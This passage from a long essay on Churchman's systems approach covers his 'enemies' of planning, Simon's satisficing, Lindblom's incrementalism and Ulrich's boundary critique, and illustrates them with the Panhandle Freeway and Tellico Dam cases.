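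By the end of the editorial, Churchman had softened the principle. He said the result was a moral problem for the profession rather than a reprimand of the management scientist. The problem is how far analysts must go in telling a manager where their solution fails. They might do just enough to protect themselves legally, or try to reach a deep shared understanding of what remains unsolved. He didn't explicitly choose between these, though his contempt for the legal version is clear. An analyst could test for shared understanding by asking the manager, a week after the briefing, what the study left out.

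### What would guarantee improvement

Someone who accepts all this may still side with the optimist in Churchman's talk to the deans, who starts small and widens the inquiry step by step. But Churchman pointed out that by the time the Pentagon's analysts were planning for the whole Defense Department, many of the main problems of national defense lay with the State Department. Widening the inquiry further would bring in the departments responsible for health, education and commerce, and eventually the United Nations.

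The optimist's model is the history of science, in which measurements improve one decimal place at a time. When a careful person measures an alcove as 48 inches, then 48.2, then 48.23, each correction is smaller than the last, and the early answers were roughly right. Widening a social inquiry may not work like that. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a freeway is worth 50 to the drivers. Including the displaced tenants subtracts 70, for a total of -20. Including new trade in the region adds 40, for a total of 20. Including the bus riders whose service gets worse subtracts 35, for a total of -15. The verdict has changed three times, and the sequence gives no reason to think it won't change again.

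Planners also have no reason to expect the effects they study first to be the largest. They tend to begin with what they already know how to measure, which for highway engineers was traffic. For gradual widening to work, something has to make the later corrections shrink, or at least give people the chance to find and correct their mistakes. Churchman called whatever does this the guarantor.

Churchman found the idea in seventeenth-century philosophy. Descartes and Leibniz thought science needed a proof that total deception is impossible and that successive approximations lead somewhere, and they looked for it in theology. Churchman told the deans that every design needs a component that guarantees it, and that in an age of acronyms one could call it the Guarantor of Design, or GOD. His serious point was that systems scientists relied on this guarantee every day and had stopped asking where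 it came from.

Churchman (1974), in *Philosophical speculations on systems design*, describes a paradox in which people can discover whether the scientific method is valid only by applying it. A company seems to have an easier time because its balance sheet shows whether it made more money than last year. But the balance sheet doesn't show whether the extra money benefited the whole society, or even the company in the long run. Even a planner who avoids irreversible changes needs some way to notice that a step went wrong. Ulrich (1994), in *Can We Secure Future-Responsive Management Through Systems Thinking and Design?*, concludes that no conceivable systems approach can make such difficulties disappear.

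Demanding a guarantor is reasonable when someone claims that gradual steps must lead to a better society, but excessive when they claim only that such steps often have, or that a particular step probably will. Long before anyone had a general proof that medicine improves, people trusted surgeons who washed their hands. Churchman didn't tell the deans what his evidence against optimism was, and the record of small reforms surely varies a good deal, for example between vaccination and urban renewal.

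### When a connection matters

The blog post *Avoiding environmental fallacy with systems thinking* (progrium, 2012) defines what Churchman called the environmental fallacy as ignoring or failing to understand the effects of a system's environment. Its examples include drug laws that deal with an immediate local problem but overlook the long-term consequences for society.

The post also mentions Galileo's equations for falling bodies, which leave out air resistance. This example works against the general lesson. Air delays a one-inch steel ball dropped from two meters by less than a thousandth of a second, too little to detect with a stopwatch, but for a parachutist air resistance matters most. Leaving it out is an error only if including it would change the answer to the question being asked.

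This is the weakest part of Churchman's argument. The steps about the school show that its cost depends on the rest of society, but they don't show that every part of society could change the decision. Suppose the school is better than the clinic by $1.1 million. One overlooked effect worth $50,000 can't reverse the choice by itself. Thirty such effects could if they all favored the clinic, because they would total $1.5 million. The town therefore needs to know its margin and an upper limit on the total value of what it has left out, but not the exact value of everything.

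Churchman could reply that the upper limit is another judgment about things nobody has examined. It is, but people can often set a limit on something without examining it closely. The town can be sure that its spending on stationery won't affect the choice between a school and a clinic, even if nobody has looked at the stationery accounts for years.

The reply has much more force for two kinds of effects. One is an effect that nobody has thought of, like telephone payments in the bank's first model, which can't appear in anyone's estimate of what is missing. The other is an effect whose size depends on a moral judgment. Terry Francois and the highway engineers could have agreed on how many households the Panhandle route would displace and still have disagreed completely about how much that mattered. An engineer who counts a poor neighborhood as blight will find, even with correct arithmetic,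 that the tenants make no difference to the result.

Ackoff made a more cautious claim than Churchman. He wrote that well-run parts "will often not" make the best possible whole. Much later, in The Systems Thinker's *Transforming the Systems Movement*, he wrote that improving the parts separately usually doesn't improve the whole. Both claims are about how often something happens, so people can check them case by case. His 1971 definition of a system's environment also included a test of relevance that leaves out anything that can't change the system's state, as Berrisford reports in *Ackoff’s ideas*.

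Ackoff and Churchman both used an architect as an example. Ackoff's architect sketches the whole house first and is willing to make a room worse if that makes the house better. Churchman's architect, in a passage Belshaw quotes in *TB871*, accepts that the house belongs to a city but considers the city irrelevant to his choices because it may be another designer's concern. He is probably right if he is designing a cottage on ten acres, but he is wrong if he is designing a forty-story tower beside a public park, and he could find that out in an afternoon by working out where the shadow falls.

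## The four enemies of the systems approach

An architect can find out which lawns a tower beside a park will shade, but the answer is of no use to someone who believes that nobody should build towers beside parks. Churchman's last major book, *The systems approach and its enemies* (1979), is largely about opponents like this. It tells part of the argument as an adventure story, which Wikiquote reproduces. A "somewhat disgruntled hero" sees people everywhere committing the environmental fallacy. He decides that politics and morality fail because they attack each problem head-on, within a narrow scope, and so create new problems. The cure seems to be comprehensiveness, even if it means using weak data and loose methods. He also counts the universities as a fearsome enemy, because academic politics keeps scholars on topics that are respectable but too narrow for a planner.

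The hero can hope to persuade people who leave things out by showing them what they missed. Churchman's four enemies are harder to persuade. He wrote that people who reason politically, morally, religiously or aesthetically do not accept that the "whole system" is real, and so do not accept that they are part of one. He had been working toward this view for ten years. *Morality and Planning* (Churchman, 1969) began with "today's growing dissent".

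Midgley (2000), in *Systemic Intervention*, uses the word "enemies" differently, applying it to mechanism, reductionism and subject/object dualism. These are roughly the ideas that the world works like a machine, that the parts explain the whole, and that the observer stands apart from what is observed. A systems thinker can try to refute these philosophical doctrines, but Churchman did not think politics or religion was a mistake for planners to correct.

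### A price and a refusal

Suppose a homeowner wants to build an extension worth $60,000 to her after building costs. It would darken her neighbor's kitchen, and the neighbor puts that loss at $15,000. A planner who forgot the neighbor can subtract the $15,000 and still find a gain of $45,000. The homeowner could pay the neighbor enough to leave them both better off. Sweeping in works well for this kind of omission.

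Suppose the extension would cover a family grave, and the neighbor says that nobody may build there, whatever they pay. Entering a loss of $1 million would put a price on the grave and justify a project worth $1.1 million, which the neighbor denies. If the planner entered an infinite loss instead, even a one-in-a-billion chance of disturbing a grave would outweigh any benefit, so nobody could dig anywhere. If two neighbors each refused something absolutely, and every plan went against one of them, every plan would carry an infinite loss and the planner could not rank them.

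A constraint comes closer, since the planner can then consider only plans that leave the grave alone. But the technique used to price the bank's staff time can also price this constraint. If the best plan that spares the grave is worth $25,000, the constraint costs the homeowner $35,000. The figure is correct, and the neighbor needn't dispute it. The neighbor's point, though, was that nobody should settle the matter by asking whether the grave is worth $35,000. A planner who treats the refusal as a high price is therefore responding to a claim the neighbor never made.

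Churchman wrote more generally that the reality the enemies offer "cannot be conceptualized, approximated, or measured". If it cannot be approximated, Singer's method, in which a rough first reading leads to a finer one, does not apply to it. For example, a first estimate of the price of something that is not for sale isn't roughly right, so it can't be refined into a better one.

The planner can fairly reply that refusals do harm, often to other people. If a town wanted the land for a clinic, patients who never agreed to the neighbor's refusal would be worse off because of it. The neighbor can admit this and still deny that any number of patients would justify giving up the grave. But the admission matters, because the patients' needs remain even if the neighbor refuses to weigh the grave against them.

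Some refusals are also bluffs. A landowner in the path of a railroad may call his field sacred to get a better offer. The planner can test this by raising the offer, and an owner who sells at $200,000 probably just had a high price. The test can mislead, though, because a family that badly needs money may sell something it still thinks nobody should buy.

### Politics

People who act politically care about who decides and about getting enough others on their side. Quotewise reproduces a passage in which Churchman asks the planner a question on behalf of each enemy. For politics, he asks whether the rational systems approach is "simply one political device", to be used when expedient.

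The Panhandle freeway is one reason to take this question seriously, since the engineers and Blake both used cost figures for his tunnel to argue their cases. Even with a perfect count of costs and benefits, a decision would have needed six votes on the Board of Supervisors.

Politics fits awkwardly among the enemies, though. Churchman wrote that part of human reality is not "in" any system, but he made this claim only for morality, religion and aesthetics. Politicians weigh things all the time, as when one trades a vote on a road for a vote on a park, but they reject the planner's claim to do the weighing for them. A planner can include a forecast of the supervisors' vote in his model, but that doesn't give him the authority to replace the vote. A similar question of authority now arises over who decides what counts as severe harm from AI.

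### Morality

In the book, Churchman asks whether morality is essentially impossible to express in concepts and words, and whether this leads people to decide as they do. Someone who objects on moral grounds may hold that an act is wrong regardless of its good results.

American endangered species law contained a refusal of this kind. *A sense of life*, Churchman's paper on the subject, appeared in a volume that the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service published in May 1978. The next month, in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill*, the Supreme Court stopped work on the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because the reservoir would destroy the known habitat of the snail darter, a three-inch fish. The Court held that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost" and declined to weigh the fish against the dam.

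Congress then created a committee of senior officials that could grant exemptions after weighing the costs and benefits. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused one for Tellico, finding that the dam's benefits didn't justify even the cost of finishing it. Later that year Congress exempted the dam, and the reservoir flooded the valley.

The committee's careful weighing protected the fish just as well as the refusal had, but only because the lake happened to be worth so little. If the lake had been worth ten times as much, the same committee could have approved the dam. A planner might take the decision as a vindication of the new procedure, but the original law had protected the snail darter without anyone having to know the lake's value.

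The example also counts against the claim that morality is inexpressible, since Congress had expressed this refusal in ordinary legal prose. Not all moralists refuse to weigh gains against losses. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, judged acts by adding up pleasures and pains, which is close to what Churchman's planner does. Churchman knew this, and in 1996 he gave a lecture comparing Bentham's ethics with Kant's. The planner's enemy is therefore only the part of morality that holds that some things must not be traded for others.

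### Religion

Cherokee plaintiffs also fought the Tellico Dam. They told a federal court that the reservoir would flood burial grounds, places where their people gathered medicine, and the site of Chota, their old capital. An appeals court ruled against them in 1980 because they had not shown that the valley was central to their religious practice. The judges had reason to ask how important the valley was to that practice, since someone may attach religious meaning to almost any piece of public land. But the question left little room for the plaintiffs' claim that the land was sacred.

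In *The Design of Inquiring Systems*, Churchman had described the religious outlook as a relationship, such as love, adoration or obedience, among people or between people and a superior being or nature. People don't normally think of such relationships as benefits they could trade for others of equal size. A parent who loves a child doesn't see a more talented child as a reasonable replacement.

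The religious challenge to planning goes beyond protecting holy places, and raises the question of whether religious imagery lies beneath every perspective, including the systems approach. Churchman was more than half persuaded that it does, because he thought planners relied on a guarantor they could not prove. He wrote in his book that business students should have to take a basic theology course, a remark that Ivanov (1993) uses as an epigraph in *Commented selections on presuppositions of participatory cooperative argumentative design and change*.

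This part of the case is weaker. An assumption isn't religious just because it is unproved. A planner who assumes that small reforms add up can at least look at what happened after earlier reforms, and can drop the assumption if the record is bad. A believer might not treat faith as something to test against evidence and drop if it fails.

### Aesthetics

The last of the four questions is what carries the values people cherish. The answer offered is "our basic aesthetic feeling", not the ego or the mind, and nobody can turn that feeling into a concept.

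Sue Bierman's complaint that the engineers hadn't counted the trees shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of omission. If the complaint is about sloppy work, the engineers can fix the problem by counting the trees. But a count leaves out what people love about the Panhandle. If the state cut down 200 old trees there and planted 400 saplings elsewhere, the count would double even though the park was gone.

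Economists have a better measure. They ask people how much they would pay to keep a place, a method Churchman discussed in a 1975 paper, *Willingness to pay and morality*. The answers show how much of their other spending people would give up. They also depend on income, so a poor visitor who is moved to tears may name a smaller sum than a rich one who finds the park pleasant. Adjusting for income would correct that bias, but the result would still measure how much people want the park, not whether it is beautiful.

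Churchman also asked whether a holistic approach is good for people at all, since it can take in "everything" and miss each particular thing. The tour that reportedly changed one supervisor's mind about the freeway would have added little to what the engineers' maps showed about the route, but it let the supervisor see the particular trees.

### Looking back at the planner

Churchman asked planners to face their enemies as real, and so to consider that politics or religion may be what is actually going on in human affairs. Planners usually treat politics and religion as interference with a sound plan. He also asked planners to examine themselves from the enemies' point of view. He wrote that the enemies let the rational mind "step outside itself" and observe itself.

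Planners seldom did this. Churchman (1974), in *Perspectives of the Systems Approach*, remarked that many systems analysts don't consciously include themselves in the system they are studying. He also noted that analysts think models describe reality reasonably well and humanists think they don't, but neither side usually explains why. A highway engineer who followed his advice would try to see the Panhandle study as a tenant saw it. To the tenant, the engineer is a salaried official from Sacramento who has a road to build and will not lose his home to it, none of which appears in the traffic forecast.

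Churchman warned that enemies are hostile and "out to stop you", but said planners should love them as they love themselves. John van Gigch, in a 2006 chapter excerpted by Ing (2018), in *The Systems Approach and its Enemies Helps Us Find the Morality*, noted that some sources distinguish an enemy, who is hated, from an adversary, who is an opponent but is not hated. By that distinction, Churchman wanted planners to see their opponents as adversaries but expect to be treated as enemies. This asymmetry is realistic, because a family about to lose its home has no duty to see the planner's point of view.

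He also wanted planners to have some of the enemy in themselves. In *Thought and Wisdom* (1982) he said that work on malnutrition should begin with "kids are starving in great numbers, damn it all!" rather than with a precise definition. A planner who starts there has made a moral judgment before weighing anything, and will use the cost figures to decide what to do about starvation, not whether to care about it.

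Werner Ulrich, in an appreciation of his teacher reprinted in 華人戴明學院's *Charles West Churchman* (2009), interpreted the book as showing that politics, morality, religion and aesthetics have a private, subjective rationality of their own and, like the systems approach, fail to be comprehensive. On this reading, planners should enter into a discourse with citizens who contest a plan and treat them as mirrors of the planner's own failure, rather than dismiss them as irrational. Similarly, a description of the German edition, Churchman (1981), recommends dealing with the enemies "constructively and self-critically".

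Ulrich's version is easier to practice, because a planning office can organize a discussion. It also makes the enemies less of a challenge. Churchman called the confrontation with them "totally different from the rational approach", and one of his four enemies may not be expressible in words. A planner who listens only to opponents who can give reasons is requiring them to become a little like planners first. The Cherokee plaintiffs faced a similar demand in court.

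Churchman did answer critics who gave reasons. Charles Christenson wrote a critical review of the book, and Churchman replied in the *Journal of Enterprise Management* in 1981 with Ulrich and Thomas Cowan. Cowan had written two papers with Churchman in 1946. Ulrich's bibliography lists the reply as three pages long, with the subtitle "counterpoint to Christenson's critique – a dialogue", but does not summarize either side. Churchman also replied to two other critics, R. A. Bryer in 1980, with Ulrich, and M. C. Jackson in 1982. These were disputes among scholars who expected arguments in return, so even the exchange about the book was not an encounter with an enemy in the book's sense.

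### A limit or a last step

On one of the two readings the book supports, the enemies mark the limit of sweeping in. If part of being human is not "in" any system, a planner can't reach it by enlarging the system, and if nobody can approximate it, nobody can add it as one more variable. After accounting for barrel wear, an inquirer might add the powder, but no variable can stand for the sacredness of a valley.

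The other answer is that meeting the enemies is the last step of sweeping in. If a systems approach begins with seeing through another person's eyes, the enemies offer the views furthest from the planner's own. The book also compares three kinds of planner. For the goal planner, reality stops at the boundaries of the problem, and for the objective planner it stops mainly at what is feasible. The ideal planner sees no "real" boundaries, and so presumably has no reason to leave the enemies out. This passage is weaker evidence than it looks, because it describes how the ideal planner thinks, and Churchman may have meant the enemies to correct that planner. The remark about the mind stepping outside itself is better evidence, because there Churchman speaks for himself. It is on the same page as his claim that part of our reality lies outside any system.

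Churchman could hold both views because sweeping in covers people as well as variables. A planner can enlarge the inquiry by inviting Bierman to the hearing, learning that she won't trade the park, and recording who refuses what. But the planner can't include her refusal in the sum without turning it into a price. The enemies therefore limit what the planner can measure. They are also the last step in the planner's understanding of the situation and his own part in it, and Churchman seems to have cared more about this understanding.

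Neither reading tells the planner when a refusal should win. Some refusals to make trade-offs deserve to lose, such as that of white homeowners who would not accept a Black family on their street at any price. Others conflict, as when one group will not allow a dam in a sacred valley and another will not leave the valley's people poor. Churchman asked planners to love their enemies, but planners can do that and still vote against them.

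## Two replies: stop at good enough, or where the choice can be defended

A planner who votes against an opponent has stopped listening, at least for that decision. Churchman said only roughly when planners may do this, which was after they had put their conclusion through the most severe test they could imagine. Other writers thought people could stop inquiring much sooner, once they had a good enough plan. Werner Ulrich thought they could stop once they could defend their omissions to the people affected by them.

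### The first acceptable offer

Economists in the 1950s usually described a rational person as someone who knows all the options, knows what will follow from each, and picks the best. Herbert Simon saw no evidence that anyone does this when a choice is at all complex. His paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) proposed a kind of rationality that fits what people can find out and calculate.

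One of his examples is a person selling a house who decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and she has to accept or refuse each before she sees the next, so she takes the first that meets her price. If that offer is $16,000, she can't know whether a later one would reach $25,000.

Choosing this way saves a lot of work. Simon tried it on two chess positions. He estimated that a game could continue in about 10²⁴ ways over the next eight moves by each player. By looking for a clearly winning position instead of the best move, he cut the number of lines of play he had to examine to fewer than 100. A player who finds a forced checkmate doesn't usually check whether there is another one.

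The seller's standard can change. Simon thought people raise their standards when acceptable options are easy to find and lower them when such options are hard to find. A more persistent person keeps the standard and looks for new options. Simon gave some students and friends a problem with a fixed list of choices, one of which could bring either a very large profit or ruin. They were extremely reluctant to stick to the list and tried to invent safer choices.

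Simon's seller also sweeps things in, but she does so when no offer is acceptable and stops when one is, whereas Singer wanted people to look harder when all their readings agreed. Singer's rule suits a laboratory that can keep measuring next year, while Simon's suits someone who has to move in June. The weakness of Simon's rule is that a seller with an acceptable offer has no reason to find out what she missed, such as a railroad company quietly buying up the whole street.

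If the seller knew what further searching would cost and what offers it would probably bring, she could work out exactly how long to hold out, and Simon shows how in his appendix. But his main argument was that people generally don't know these costs. His seller starts with a high price, watches what people offer, and adjusts it until she gets an offer she will take. Simon called this the kind of rational adjustment that people find "good enough".

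He applied the same idea to groups, whose members may want things that have no common measure. An option is satisfactory if it meets each member's minimum. If a neighbor would not allow an extension over a family grave at any price, the planner can treat sparing the grave as the neighbor's minimum and look for a plan that meets it along with everyone else's. The planner doesn't have to put a price on the grave, because he isn't trying to maximize anything. When no plan meets every minimum, though, someone has to find a new option or lower a minimum, and the neighbor has already refused to lower his.

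### Small steps

The political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) made a similar case for governments in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*. He imagined an official who has to deal with inflation. The official could list every value at stake, including full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings. He would then have to find out how much of each people would trade for the others, and compare every possible policy, from central control of all prices to no controls at all. Lindblom called this the root method and thought nobody could use it on a complex question.

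Under what Lindblom called the branch method, the official aims at stable prices, perhaps with some concern for jobs. He compares the few policies that occur to him, most of them familiar from past controversies, and predicts their effects from what happened after similar small changes. If pressed, Lindblom wrote, the official would quickly admit that he was ignoring many values and many possible consequences. He expects to get only part of what he wants and to repeat the process as conditions change. Lindblom thought this protects the official from serious lasting mistakes, partly because earlier steps have taught him what another one is likely to do.

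Lindblom also addressed the worry about what the official ignores. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, a later review of his theory, he held that every important interest has a watchdog who will protest when a policy neglects it, and that bargaining among these watchdogs can often secure "a more comprehensive regard for the values of the whole society" than any analyst could. This seriously challenges Churchman, because on this view inquirers can each keep a narrow boundary while their opponents do the sweeping in.

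The San Francisco case partly supports Lindblom's argument. Other people forced the city to consider the tenants whom the highway engineers had ignored, but the tenants' decisive advocate joined the Board of Supervisors' debate thirteen years after the city had approved the plan. The thousands of people displaced by the interchange in Miami evidently had no watchdog strong enough to stop it. Interests get watchdogs when they have money, votes or organization, so an analyst who relies on protest to correct his omissions will tend to leave out the people least able to protest.

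Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, judges that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning has held up well. Lindblom's positive advice depends more on circumstances. Pal, in *Assessing incrementalism*, identifies five assumptions behind incrementalism, among them that governments can remedy and reverse decisions made in small steps, and that American politics is the model of how interests adjust to one another. A central bank can reverse a quarter-point rise in interest rates the next month, but a city can't restore the houses it has demolished, even if it demolished them one block at a time.

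### When the money runs out

Horst Rittel, whose seminar had given Churchman the term "wicked problem", and the city planner Melvin Webber later wrote the best-known account of such problems, *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They argued that the search for a scientific basis for social policy is bound to fail, partly because a wicked problem has no stopping rule. A chess player knows when the game is over and a mathematician knows when an equation is solved, but a planner can always try to understand the problem better. Planners stop because they run out of time, money or patience, and then declare the result good enough.

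This picture is less flattering than Simon's. The planner stops because the budget is gone, while Simon's seller stops because an offer meets her standard. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, but it helps to know whether the planner wrote down his standard before the money ran out. A seller who set her standard at $15,000 in March and takes $15,500 in June has met it. If she takes $11,000 in June, she may be quite right to do so, but she should admit to herself and her family that she has lowered her standard.

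Rittel and Webber also support Lindblom only in part. They pointed out that a city can't build a freeway as an experiment and easily correct it if it turns out badly. They thought small improvements could get in the way of larger ones, too. An office that computerizes its paperwork may save money, but doing so makes the old way of organizing the office more expensive to change.

Ida Hoos, a sociologist in Churchman's laboratory at Berkeley, studied a case where a contract set the stopping point. In the mid-1960s California hired aerospace companies to apply systems analysis, the method they had used on missiles and spacecraft, to crime, waste, transportation and the state's information systems, and later to welfare. In *A Critique on the Application of Systems Analysis to Social Problems*, Hoos (1967) wrote that it was one thing to hire a company to train a few thousand people and another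 to ask an industry "how to cope with crime in our society in six months".

A company fulfilled its contract by delivering a report on time. If officials were disappointed, it called the report a first cut and promised better information and greater refinement under a follow-on contract. So the company had a financial reason to present the work as complete at the deadline and to say soon afterward that more was needed. Officials also had reason to go along with this, because handing a problem to outside experts protected them from accusations of delay, even if nobody ever solved it.

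The companies sold the studies as analyses of the total system. Hoos found that systems engineers tended to include every available bit of data, however irrelevant, in case it was useful one day. Yet the studies overlooked important variables. Sweeping in what matters takes someone who knows the subject, but a member of a five-person team might become its "demography specialist" with, at best, an undergraduate minor in demography. Hoos also found that the teams often ignored the specialists they had engaged as consultants.

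Hoos also described how widening an inquiry can harm the people it includes. A national information system then under development would hold an American's school grades, religious and political affiliations, medical history and criminal record. Even someone with nothing to hide might find that the system had put him in a risky group. Churchman worried about the people inquirers leave out, but this man would have been better off left out. Sometimes the best reason to stop is that the next fact is none of the inquirer's business, even if it is relevant and easy to collect.

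Hoos wrote that it was too early for firm conclusions, that she didn't mean to disparage all quantitative methods, and that the studies varied widely in quality. Engineers did better on waste, where they could draw on sanitary engineering, so some of the failures may have come from poor staffing rather than the method. She hoped that multidisciplinary teams would do better.

### What "feasible" means

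Churchman had already attacked the practical person's defense of such work. His 1966 paper on large models used the example of a proposed information system for California, one of the subjects the state had given to the aerospace companies. The proposal didn't address whether the state needed a Department of Motor Vehicles or educational records. As he understood the defense, analysts have to begin somewhere, so they should begin with what is feasible and let experience correct their mistakes.

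Churchman called this philosophy "absolutely correct" because it is empty. "Feasible" means capable of being done, so the advice is to do what can be done, and nobody can do anything else. In mathematical programming a feasible plan meets all the constraints, but doing nothing often meets them too, and practical people don't mean that either. Churchman thought they really mean a plan "people will accept". That is political advice, and it may be bad advice, since politicians who avoid controversy are sometimes very bad politicians. He thought the real problem was to find out what people could do without ruining themselves through irreversible steps.

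He named neither Simon nor Lindblom, and his argument affects them differently. Simon had already dealt with the point about doing nothing. In Simon's version, the planner adds a minimum payoff to the constraints, so a plan that does nothing fails unless doing nothing is good enough. The difficulty is then choosing the minimum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one freeway route would carry 10,000 more cars an hour and displace 800 households, and another would carry 6,000 more cars and displace 100. If the standard is at least 8,000 cars, only the larger road passes. If the standard is at most 200 households, only the smaller one passes. If a city requires both, neither passes. Simon's procedure can be followed in each case, but the outcome depends entirely on the standard somebody chose.

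No one is entitled to set a city's price the way a homeowner is entitled to set her own. Rittel and Webber thought that a society with many different groups has no undisputable public good and no objective definition of equity. If they are right, there is no correct number of households to displace for the engineers to find. Churchman therefore has the better argument here. Calling a plan "feasible" hides a political judgment, and so does calling it "good enough" whenever one group sets the standard and another lives with the result.

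Lindblom would have agreed that the judgment is political, since he wanted politics to make it. Churchman's charge applies to analysts who present a guess about what voters will tolerate as a technical finding, but not to someone who openly leaves the matter to bargaining. The better objections to Lindblom are that some interests have no watchdog and that some steps can't be reversed.

Simon and Lindblom are right that people may stop inquiring. Churchman himself argued that nobody can understand the whole, so he could hardly require that understanding before every decision. He wrote that in some ways he preferred the advice to "do what is incapable of being done", but that joke would not have helped a supervisor on the day of the vote. Searching takes time and money, and a person who stops at a reasonable standard hasn't made a mistake just because something better turns up later.

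Kathleen Archibald, at the RAND Corporation, tried to combine the approaches. Her *Three Views of the Expert's Role in Policy-Making* (1970) associated systems analysis with economic rationality and Lindblom's small steps with political rationality. She proposed adding a "clinical" approach, which concentrates on relations among people and on changing organizations, so that more people in the client organization could take part in decisions. This would have given more employees of a highway department a say in what counted as good enough, but it would not have given one to the Panhandle's tenants, because they didn't work there.

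### A boundary that others can challenge

Ulrich's *The Metaphysics of Design* (1980), published after Simon's Nobel prize, stages a fictitious debate between Simon and Churchman on what it means to deal rationally with complexity. Ulrich's own position takes something from each. In *Some difficulties of ecological thinking, considered from a critical systems perspective* (1993), he accepted that people need the idea of a comprehensive view but held that nobody can achieve one. He argued that believing otherwise turns a useful reminder of ignorance into a false claim to superior knowledge, and he thought some environmentalists were in danger of doing this.

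If every inquiry leaves things out, leaving things out can't be what makes an inquiry irrational. Ulrich judges an inquiry by whether the inquirer discloses its boundary, limits the claim to fit that boundary, and gives other people a real opportunity to dispute it. In *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics*, he writes that no method can find the "right" boundary. Which boundary people should act on is "a question of legitimacy rather than of validity", and he thinks democratic institutions should decide it once everyone can see what each proposal leaves out.

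On this view, the highway engineers were free to study only traffic. They could have defended the claim that the Panhandle route would carry more cars than the alternatives, but not, on the same evidence, that San Francisco should build it. A narrow study is honest if its claim is equally narrow, so this view improves on Churchman's "Wicked Problems" editorial, which held that taming part of a problem was itself morally wrong.

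Ulrich also asks for more than disclosure. Churchman pointed out that a busy official can read a truthful warning and still come away misled, so Ulrich wants to help other people object. He calls for "symmetry of critical competence" between experts and citizens. An engineer knows far more than a tenant about concrete and traffic, but this gives him no special authority on whether the tenant's home should count. If the tenant can show that the engineer's conclusion depends on leaving out homes, she can challenge it without checking the traffic figures.

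Midgley, who has used Ulrich's ideas in community projects, reaches a similar conclusion about how wide a boundary should be. He interprets Churchman as wanting to push the boundaries out as far as possible without including so much that nobody can understand the result. He reports Ulrich's view that the widest possible boundary is not necessarily the most rational, because time and resources are limited. Midgley recommends exploring several possible boundaries, which he thinks gets closer to comprehensiveness than taking any one of them for granted.

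This takes little work. Suppose a planner works out the freeway decision twice, first counting only drivers and then counting tenants as well. If both versions lead to the same route, the argument over whether to include the tenants doesn't affect this choice. If they differ, the planner knows that argument matters and can spend the remaining time on it instead of on better traffic forecasts. Both boundaries could still leave out the same thing, as two rival models can, which is a reason to let opponents propose one of them.

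Under Ulrich's approach, planners ask whether the people affected have been able to object to what was left out, and whether the planners have answered them. A planning office could truthfully answer yes to both, whereas nobody can truthfully claim to have considered everything. The approach also gives the people who will live with a standard a part in setting it, which was missing from Simon's account.

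But Ulrich's distinction between legitimacy and validity is too tidy. Suppose the army, the factory and the inspectors agree, after an open discussion, to ignore barrel wear in the ammunition test. The barrel will still wear out, and they will reject good bullets. Whether to consider tenants is mostly a question of values, but whether barrel wear matters is a question of fact, which agreement can't settle. Many boundary judgments involve both, such as a town's decision not to study flooding, which may be legitimate but doesn't make a flood less likely.

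### People who are not in the room

Midgley reports that Ulrich considers a boundary judgment truly rational only if the inquirer has agreed on it in dialogue with everyone involved in or affected by the plan. Those involved help design or run the plan. Those affected only live with its consequences, and an invitation alone is not enough to bring them into the dialogue.

In the late 1990s Midgley and his colleagues helped design services for people under sixteen who were living on the streets. Adults tend to regard children as less rational, and professionals had another reason to discount these children because some survived by begging, petty crime or prostitution. The researchers let the young people develop their ideas out of the professionals' hearing and used the same planning methods with both groups. If the children had made drawings while the adults wrote a plan, the adults might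 have treated their own work as the only proper plan.

The method itself can exclude people. In a comment on Ulrich's article on boundaries, a master's student named Michelle wrote that people she had interviewed liked the spirit of his questions but found them wordy and hard to use for those who most need to question experts. Ulrich replied that the questions are as long as they need to be, that short versions are usually enough, and that students from many fields had grasped them quickly. That is encouraging, but students and professionals are probably not the people who have the most trouble being heard.

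Future generations and nonhuman nature can't take part in a meeting, however well someone runs it, so Ulrich wants somebody to argue their case as a witness. The snail darter had witnesses of this kind in the Supreme Court. But people choose the witnesses, and nobody can ask a person born in 2150 whether a witness represented them fairly. Two environmental groups might claim to speak for the same future people and ask for opposite things.

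Inviting everyone affected is also circular, because a planner must first know whom the plan will affect, which is one of the things the inquiry is supposed to find out. A new factory may raise rents ten miles away, where no tenant has heard of it. If finding all the affected people requires tracing all the effects, the planner again has to understand the whole system, as Churchman demanded. Ulrich can fairly reply that he asks planners only to admit the gaps and remain open to people who turn up later. That makes a boundary easier to correct, but planners will still act on boundaries that some of the affected never had a chance to dispute.

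Some people could take part but prefer not to. Ulrich discusses companies and officials who are comfortable with things as they are and do not want to give reasons. He concedes that such people tend to respond only to costs, and that societies unfortunately need means other than argument to move them. He hopes democratic institutions will control the use of those means.

### When the talking has to end

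Suppose a plan affects 5,000 households and one person from each speaks for three minutes at a hearing. The hearing would last 250 hours, more than six working weeks, with no time for replies. Representatives would shorten it, but someone has to choose them and decide which differences among the households they may ignore. The choice of speakers is another boundary judgment, and if people must agree on it first, they need an earlier discussion to settle it.

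Waiting also has consequences, because the existing arrangement stays in place while people talk, and those who benefit from it have a reason to keep talking. If a decision requires everyone's agreement, a single household can block it, and a household that can wait has more bargaining power than one that needs a new home this winter. A long enough discussion may therefore favor whoever can afford the best lawyer, even though the requirement was supposed to protect people with little power.

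Quick agreement isn't much better. In the same paper that attacked the feasible, Churchman recalled faculty meetings at which the chairman announced that everyone could surely agree, and an unbelievable series of recommendations followed. "We can all agree to do the stupidest things," he wrote. People may agree because they are tired or want to be polite to a colleague they will see tomorrow, so their agreement doesn't prove that a planner's boundary is sound.

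In practice Ulrich leaves the decision to democratic procedures rather than universal agreement, so a council can vote even if some people still object. This solves the practical problem, because a vote can take place on a fixed day. But it gives up some of what agreement was supposed to guarantee, since a majority can listen carefully to a neighborhood and still outvote it, and the residents have to live with the consequences.

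The supervisors' six-to-five vote against the Panhandle Freeway was legitimate in this sense, and a six-to-five vote in favor would have been equally legitimate. We cannot tell from Ulrich's account whether the postponement during which two of them changed their minds should have lasted one week or thirty.

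## Why a safety case needs a closed scope

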